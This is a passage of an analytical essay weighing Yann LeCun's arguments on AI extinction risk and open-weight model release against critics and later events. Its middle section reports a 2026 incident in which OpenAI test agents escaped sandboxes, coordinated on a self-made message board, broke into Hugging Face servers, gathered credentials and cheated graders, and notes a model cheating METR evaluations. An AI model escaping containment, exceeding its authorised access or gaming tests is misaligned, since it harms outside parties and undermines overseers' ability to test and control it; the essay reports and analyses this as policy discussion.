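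LeCun told TIME that "the Eliezer Yudkowskys of the world" imagine developers switching on a superintelligence that nobody has tested. He compared this to building the first transatlantic jet in 1960 and putting a thousand people on it without a test flight, which "would be stupid". This is a good answer to anyone who thinks developers will skip testing altogether, but it is less useful if a system could do serious damage during the tests, or if its behaviour in them doesn't reliably predict what it will do later.

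LeCun relies on defensive AI to protect against reckless or malicious developers. In 2019 he said these systems would be like police with jurisdiction over other AI systems but not humans. Bengio inferred from Russell's comments that they could make matters worse, because the defenders would be armed and might have badly specified objectives of their own. LeCun's claim that a specialised defender "will win every time" also assumes that its designers know what it will have to defend against.

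### How much time people would have

By the end of the 2019 debate, the two sides were closer than their tone suggested. LeCun hoped they could agree that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update a machine's objectives and must do so whenever bad effects emerge. He thought they might still disagree about the risk of accidentally building a machine with bad, unchangeable objectives and enough power to threaten humanity.

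LeCun's example of successful correction was his employer, Facebook, which had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell took this as proof of his own point, since Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun called the story unremarkable, because bad side effects had appeared and the company had dealt with them. Both descriptions are accurate. The risk of extinction depends on whether people would have time to correct a much more powerful system, and Bengio suspected that they might not. He said stronger systems would find it easier to exploit a flaw in their objectives and each mistake would do more harm, which leaves little time to react.

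Bengio also suggested that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, whereas Russell was not. He made up the figure as an illustration, but people could agree on such odds and still disagree about what to do. If failure killed all eight billion people, a 0.1% chance of it would mean eight million expected deaths.

Bengio's view then fell somewhere between those of the two men. He said it seemed reasonable to think that people would manage the problem in future, and that he and LeCun were both describing something quite different from the Terminator scenarios in the media. He has since become much more worried, warning that machines with their own "preservation goals" could put humanity at risk of extinction within ten years (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*).

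### The Hugging Face incident

LeCun objected in 2019 that Russell's worry didn't apply to current systems because "essentially no AI system today is autonomous". By 2026 companies were running large numbers of AI agents, and in July some of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes what happened when the company tested how well several models could hack, with fewer safeguards than it uses for public products. The agents were supposed to work separately in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that limit what a program can reach, but they found ways onto the internet and set up a message board where they swapped discoveries and divided up the work. Some then went looking for solutions to their test problems on Hugging Face, where they ran code on dozens of servers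 and obtained a limited amount of private data. An internal research model that OpenAI had never meant to release did most of this.

The test, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Most agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but believed the grader would also check whether they had used the intended method. It didn't, so breaking into Hugging Face didn't improve their scores.

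According to *'I think he's completely deluded'* (Constantin, 2026), LeCun told Fortune on October 1 that he had "zero concerns" about the recent incidents with rogue agents. He called the incidents "totally preventable" and thought many labs understood too little about security. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", but the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed".

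The agents got out because their sandboxes leaked, and OpenAI missed several chances to notice. The first message dates from May 12, during training. An internal team saw some of the activity in late May, but the leaders who responded to a related security incident in July did not realise what it meant. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until July 20. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) likewise listed as a main takeaway that OpenAI had not known what its agents were doing.

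LeCun's reading doesn't explain why the agents, unasked, attacked a company that had nothing to do with their task. One agent noted in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and added, "Yet goal solution." Another recognised that its instructions covered the test target and not Hugging Face, and paused until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The agents were doing what OpenAI had asked in the loose sense that they were trying to solve the tasks, but in that sense they resemble Russell's coffee robot, which also does exactly what its objective rewards.

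The incident is some evidence for instrumental convergence. According to OpenAI, some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. Nobody had given them the goal of gaining power. But training may partly explain this behavior. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training had reinforced it. The agents may have been repeating habits that had been rewarded before, rather than working out for themselves that access would be useful. The difference hardly mattered for Hugging Face, but it affects the remedy, because developers can try to stop rewarding a bad habit, whereas Russell's argument applies to any fixed goal.

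LeCun could fairly say that these agents were LLMs and not the objective-driven systems he proposes, so the incident did not test his guardrails. He could also say that it followed the pattern he expects with new technology, in which something fails, people survive and engineers fix the problem. OpenAI locked away the model's weights, delayed its largest training runs and tightened its security. It also called the episode a "warning shot" and expects other developers' models, including open ones, to reach similar abilities soon.

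The incident is harder to reconcile with his assurance that people won't deploy unsafe systems. OpenAI had not deployed the main model, and the harm came from the tests it runs to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. Those tests may also be getting less informative. Fortune (2026) reported that the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, had tried to cheat so often in evaluations by METR, an independent testing organisation, that METR could not confidently assess its capabilities.

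## Whether releasing models openly makes people safer

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI could restrict access to the weights of the model responsible. A developer that has published its weights can't do this, because strangers already have copies. LeCun still thinks releasing models openly is safer, mainly because he worries about who will control the machines people come to rely on.

### The case for openness

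LeCun expects AI assistants to replace search engines and to supply most of what people read and know. He told TIME that a single West Coast company could not have produced Wikipedia, and that assistants will likewise need help from people around the world. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that no assistant can be unbiased, since people disagree about what counts as bias. His remedy is to have many different sources, as democracies do with the press.

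Few companies can afford to train a large model from scratch. LeCun therefore wants some of those companies to release their models' weights, so that other groups can fine-tune the models (train them further) on their own data. As examples, he told Fridman that a founder of the Indian company Infosys was paying for a version of Llama 2 that would work in all 22 of India's official languages, and that a former colleague wanted to give people in Senegal, where doctors are scarce, medical information in their own languages.

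The argument for open release is the best part of LeCun's case. Even Wright, who attacked LeCun's attitude to risk, called it "a pretty strong argument". Wright added that it is frightening to imagine either countless bots recruiting for cults or one "Big Brother" with a monopoly on AI persuasion.

But the argument supports releasing models good enough to be useful assistants, which need not include the most capable model available. In *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023), LeCun told a US Senate committee that openness "doesn't mean that every model can or should be open sourced". When TIME asked him four months later whether Meta's policy would still be right as models approached human-level intelligence, he said, "The first-order answer is yes."

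He also told the senators that openness would make AI safer and speed up progress, because outside researchers could find a model's weaknesses and help fix them. He expected openness to keep the United States ahead, because Americans would improve their models faster than adversaries could adopt them. Wright saw the speed as a drawback because societies need time to adapt.

This is also why he wants governments to regulate products and leave research alone. According to PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn*, he told the Financial Times in October 2023 that regulating AI research and development was "incredibly counterproductive", and that those who wanted it were after "regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety". He was milder in his Senate testimony, which he gave as a Meta executive. There he welcomed work with regulators on standards for red teaming, in which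 testers try to make a model misbehave. Such standards can apply to a model before anyone has built a product with it.

### The argument in politics

Many people were already making this case before the Wired interview. Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* called openness "an antidote, not a poison". According to DistilINFO, it came out during the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. LeCun signed it, as did Andrew Ng, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the Nobel laureate Maria Ressa. The statement acknowledged that criminals could abuse open models but said the same was true of closed ones. Its signatories differed on how developers should release models, so it is weak evidence that they all agreed with LeCun.

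At the same time, the European Union was finishing its AI Act. The dispute was over foundation models, large models that other companies build products on. Fortune (2023) reported in November that France, Germany and Italy wanted the makers of these models to regulate themselves, with stricter rules for high-risk uses. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, an essay on fast.ai, also favoured regulating applications over restricting models.

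Arthur Mensch of the French company Mistral compared AI models to the programming language C, in a passage that Willison (2023) quoted. Governments ban malware, he argued, but they don't regulate C just because someone can write malware in it. A capable model might supply the skill to write malware, which C does not, and this weakens the comparison.

In early December, *EU's AI Act could exclude open-source models from regulation* (Coulter, Mukherjee and Foo, 2023) reported that a draft of the Act left out most open-source AI. LeCun complained that negotiators had added the rules for foundation models "late in the text". Marcus pointed out in *Meta’s Chief AI Officer is lying about the EU AI Act* that the French government had raised the subject in May 2022.

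The final Act gave LeCun's side part of what it wanted. *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (Osborne, 2025) explains that developers of ordinary open models don't have to supply technical documentation, though they must respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model whose training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of those models, open or closed, must test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from hackers. It is hard to see how the last duty could apply to weights that anyone can download.

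California's 2024 bill SB 1047 caused a fiercer fight. It covered models that cost at least $100 million to train. Developers would have had to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe, such as mass deaths or $500 million in damage. They would also have had to be able to shut the model down. *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024) quotes LeCun as warning that "Meta will be fine, but AI start-ups will just die".

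Lovely replied that the $100 million threshold excluded small companies, and that the bill's author, Scott Wiener, had amended it so that the shutdown rule did not apply to open models. The threshold does not address LeCun's fear that large companies would stop releasing the models that start-ups build on. The developer of an open model would have been responsible for copies that other people altered, and a cautious company might well have decided not to release it. But people worry about open models because of these altered copies, so the bill could not have removed this responsibility without ignoring the danger.

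Others shared LeCun's objection. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) argued that the bill as written would cover almost no large models, and that a version covering them would block all large open releases. The AI Alliance, which Meta and IBM had launched, said the bill would make people more dependent on proprietary systems. Carnegie Endowment (2024) recorded the wider complaint that the bill regulated model development rather than the harm people did with models.

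Hinton supported the bill. VentureBeat reported that LeCun responded the next day by accusing many of the bill's supporters of having a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill at the end of September 2024, so it is unknown whether it would have ended open releases.

In July 2024, while the bill was before the legislature, Mark Zuckerberg published an open letter, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". He repeated LeCun's argument that a few companies should not hold all the power. He also gave a commercial motive: Meta had suffered from building its services on Apple's closed platform and did not want to depend on a rival again (Shibu, 2024, *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’*). Doubters quoted in The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI’s ‘open source’ evangelist* (2024) thought that Meta had started late and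 wanted to undercut the leaders with a free product, a motive compatible with the other two.

The Mozilla statement and the fight over the EU's draft came before the Wired interview, and the later campaigns used arguments that LeCun had already made to the Senate. These efforts clearly shared his argument, but the timing makes it hard to show that they got it from the interview. Critics of open models did reply directly to the interview, objecting to what LeCun had said about terrorists.

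### Terrorists and 2,000 GPUs

The researcher Daniel Eth made two objections to LeCun's claim that terrorists would need 2,000 hidden GPUs, money and talent. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #44*, a weekly newsletter, quoted them within days of the interview:

- If people are safe because terrorists can't get enough chips, then LeCun agrees that it is sometimes good for people to face limits on what they can do with AI. The rest is "haggling on price".
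- If doing anything serious with an open model takes a fortune in hardware and rare skills, then openness doesn't give ordinary people much power either. "You can’t have it both ways", Eth wrote.

LeCun has a partial answer to both objections. He can observe that terrorists lack hardware without endorsing a policy of denying it to them. He can also say, consistently, that a medical assistant in a Senegalese language needs little hardware and a catastrophic attack needs a lot. But then he has to show that the attack does need a lot, and will still need it as chips improve.

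Mowshowitz argued that if a shortage of chips is what stops terrorists, governments that allow open releases must monitor who has chips far more strictly than if they only wanted to know who was training large models. The number of chips worth monitoring would also shrink every year. He asked why anyone would need 2,000 GPUs "even now".

A rough calculation suggests that LeCun was thinking about training. Suppose each chip performs 4×10^14 useful calculations per second, a realistic figure for the best chips of 2023. Then 2,000 of them would take this long to reach the EU's threshold for systemic risk:

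10^25 ÷ (2,000 × 4×10^14) = 1.25×10^7 seconds ≈ 145 days

About 2,000 GPUs can train a very large model in five months or so. LeCun is right that they would be hard to hide. He told Lex Fridman that one GPU draws between half a kilowatt and a kilowatt, so 2,000 of them would need one or two megawatts, roughly the average consumption of a thousand American homes.

Running a model that someone else has trained takes much less hardware than training one. Qwen 2 72B, a Chinese open-weight model from 2024, has 72 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 144 gigabytes, which fits on two data-centre GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Storing the weights less precisely, at half a byte each, reduces the total to 36 gigabytes but lowers the model's quality somewhat. By November 2026, Willison was running a newer Qwen model with 27 billion weights on his laptop.

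Fine-tuning needs more hardware than running a model but far less than training one from scratch. LeCun's case for open models depends on this. He told Fridman that once a model is open, "anybody can fine tune" it, including groups of citizens. If so, a criminal group can also fine-tune it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

The figure of 2,000 GPUs is wrong as a general answer to fears about misuse, because it refers to training a model, and people who download an openly released model can skip that step. A terrorist group might still need a large cluster for some purposes, such as running thousands of copies at once.

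LeCun's remark that "not even China" had the resources has also held up poorly. Six months after the interview, *What policy makers need to know about AI* listed two Chinese open models, Qwen 2 72B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, as generally stronger than Meta's Llama 3. By mid-2026 Chinese laboratories led the world in open models. The US chip embargo may have slowed them, but it did not stop them from training competitive models.

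Zuckerberg made a different assumption about China in his letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. In a passage Hasnain quotes, he described China as a state "with massive resources" and argued that it would steal closed models anyway, since they fit on a thumb drive. If he was right, closed models offer less protection against governments than their developers suggest, though keeping models closed could still keep the weights from people without an intelligence agency's resources.

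### Good AI against bad AI

Besides citing a shortage of chips, LeCun argued that technology should be released widely so that progress is fast and "the bad guys always trail behind". He was responding to TIME's interviewer, who had suggested that attackers might have an advantage over defenders, and he summed up his answer as "my good AI against your bad AI".

An open release does not by itself put defenders ahead, because attackers can download the model on the same day. Defenders stay ahead only if they have something else, such as more chips, more skilled people or better unreleased models. LeCun can reasonably say that banks and governments have more chips and skilled people than criminals do. Better unreleased models would help too, but that is an argument for keeping some models closed. Mowshowitz made this argument in 2023, when he wrote that people should worry much less about open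 models because proprietary ones are better.

Even a well-equipped defender can have a harder job than the attacker. LeCun's favourite example is propaganda. He told Fridman that a hostile state's AI would have to get past each citizen's own assistant, which would treat its messages like spam. Filtering could work well for spam because a fraudulent email that gets through might only cost somebody some money. But if a defence against engineered viruses stopped 999 of 1,000 attempts, the remaining one could start a pandemic. Vaccines also take time to make and distribute, however quickly an AI designs them.

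When LeCun compared defensive AI to police and armies, the interviewer objected that they have a monopoly on force, which open models would take away. LeCun replied that anyone in the US can buy a gun. Asked whether that was going well, he said guns were a much bigger danger to North Americans than AI. The gun comparison hardly helps his case, since it suggests that spreading a dangerous tool widely can do lasting harm even where the police are well armed.

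Open release also weakens his argument that engineers will fix AI as they fixed the jet engine. When an engine has a dangerous fault, regulators can ground every aircraft that uses it. The developer of an open model can publish a better version, but people who want the faulty one can keep using it.

LeCun told Fridman that developers could build a minimum set of guardrails into open systems to "guarantee" that the systems were not dangerous. But if the household robot's software were open, anyone with a copy could change its 1,000-unit penalty for hitting a person to zero. Guardrails in open systems could still prevent accidents, because honest users would leave them alone, but they would not prevent deliberate misuse.

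Product regulation would do little to stop people from misusing open models. Regulators can inspect a company that sells diagnostic systems to hospitals, but someone who downloads weights to plan an attack isn't selling a product and won't apply for approval. Governments can punish the attacker afterwards, as they punish people who write malware. That may be enough for fraud, but it is a poor remedy for an attack that kills many people.

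### How much help models give to attackers

All this matters only if open models make attacks easier, and LeCun told TIME that they didn't. He cited a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. By his account, it found that current AI systems would not help someone plan a biological attack at all, because they could only repeat public information that people could find with Google. He told Fridman that a growing number of studies supported this view.

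A search engine is the right comparison, since a model that repeats information that is already easy to find adds no new danger. But LeCun was describing the systems of early 2024, and part of his explanation was that they could not invent anything new. The mathematical results of 2026 remove that reason for thinking AI could not design a virus, though they don't show that it can.

His other reason has held up better. He told Fridman that instructions are only a small part of making a weapon. Fifty experienced engineers with exact plans for a rocket engine would still blow up a dozen before one worked, he said, and biologists say the same of laboratory work. The need for practical skill is a real obstacle, and a model trained only on written accounts of experiments might not remove it.

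He also argued that countries avoid biological weapons because they can't protect their own people from them. He said nobody had ever used such weapons, but Japan spread plague in China during the Second World War. The risk of harming their own side also does little to deter groups that want to kill as many people as possible.

Cyberattacks, like the one on Hugging Face, don't require a laboratory. If open models reach similar abilities, as OpenAI expects, anyone with enough hardware could run such agents without a developer watching for misuse. Defenders could use the same models to find and fix weaknesses first, so "good AI against bad AI" is also most likely to work in software. The outcome would depend on how quickly hospitals, small companies and local governments install the fixes.

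LeCun told TIME that "future systems are a different story" and would need an analysis of risks and benefits. This is sensible, but the analysis has to come before a release, because the decision cannot be changed afterwards. The EU requires a similar analysis from developers whose models pose a systemic risk. LeCun's remaining disagreement with such rules is over whether governments should make the testing compulsory and who should judge the results.

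### Levy and LeCun in 2026

When Levy interviewed LeCun again at VivaTech in 2026, Meta had largely stopped releasing its leading models openly. Levy remarked that people no longer looked to Meta to carry the torch for openness. LeCun replied, "Carrying the PyTorch", a pun on the name of the widely used AI software that Meta created and gave away.

According to French Tech Journal, LeCun compared those who would block open AI to the Catholic Church and the Ottoman Empire, which resisted the printing press, and said they were taking the position of "a medieval obscurantist". He saw "a big arrogance and superiority complex" in the belief that only a few people can be trusted to control AI. On security, he said people had also dealt with the spam and scams that email brought. TechCentral.ie quoted a more moderate statement from the same fair: "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no."

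The printing press may be a better analogy than LeCun intends. He told Fridman that it brought the Enlightenment but also some 200 years of religious conflict in Europe. Almost everyone would agree that printing was worth having, but Europe survived those wars, while the people who want to restrict the most capable models fear a disaster that humanity would not survive.

Meta's retreat fits poorly with LeCun's account of what threatens openness. For years he had warned that frightened scientists and self-interested rivals would persuade governments to ban it. California's bill failed and Europe's law allows open releases, yet Meta pulled back. LeCun had told Fridman in 2024 that openness suited the company because it had to build the models for its own users in any case, and giving them away did not hurt its revenue. A policy adopted for such reasons lasts only as long as the company believes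 they hold.

Open models have nevertheless thrived, because Chinese companies kept releasing them. This partly confirms LeCun's prediction that open platforms would spread. But he told the Senate that openness would help keep the leading models American and faithful to American values, and the reverse has happened. The Chinese releases also limit what any one country can achieve by restricting its own. If a Chinese model of similar ability is already free to download, keeping an American one closed does little to stop a terrorist, though it would still matter for a model well ahead of everything available.

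LeCun now puts his hopes in Project Tapestry, which he is promoting through the AI Alliance. It would use federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without handing over their data. If it works, no single company could end the supply of open models by deciding to stop releasing them. When Levy asked when this would happen, LeCun pointed to national models in Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates and India and said, "It's happening now." Those projects are separate from Tapestry, which he has said elsewhere he hopes to have in production by early 2027.
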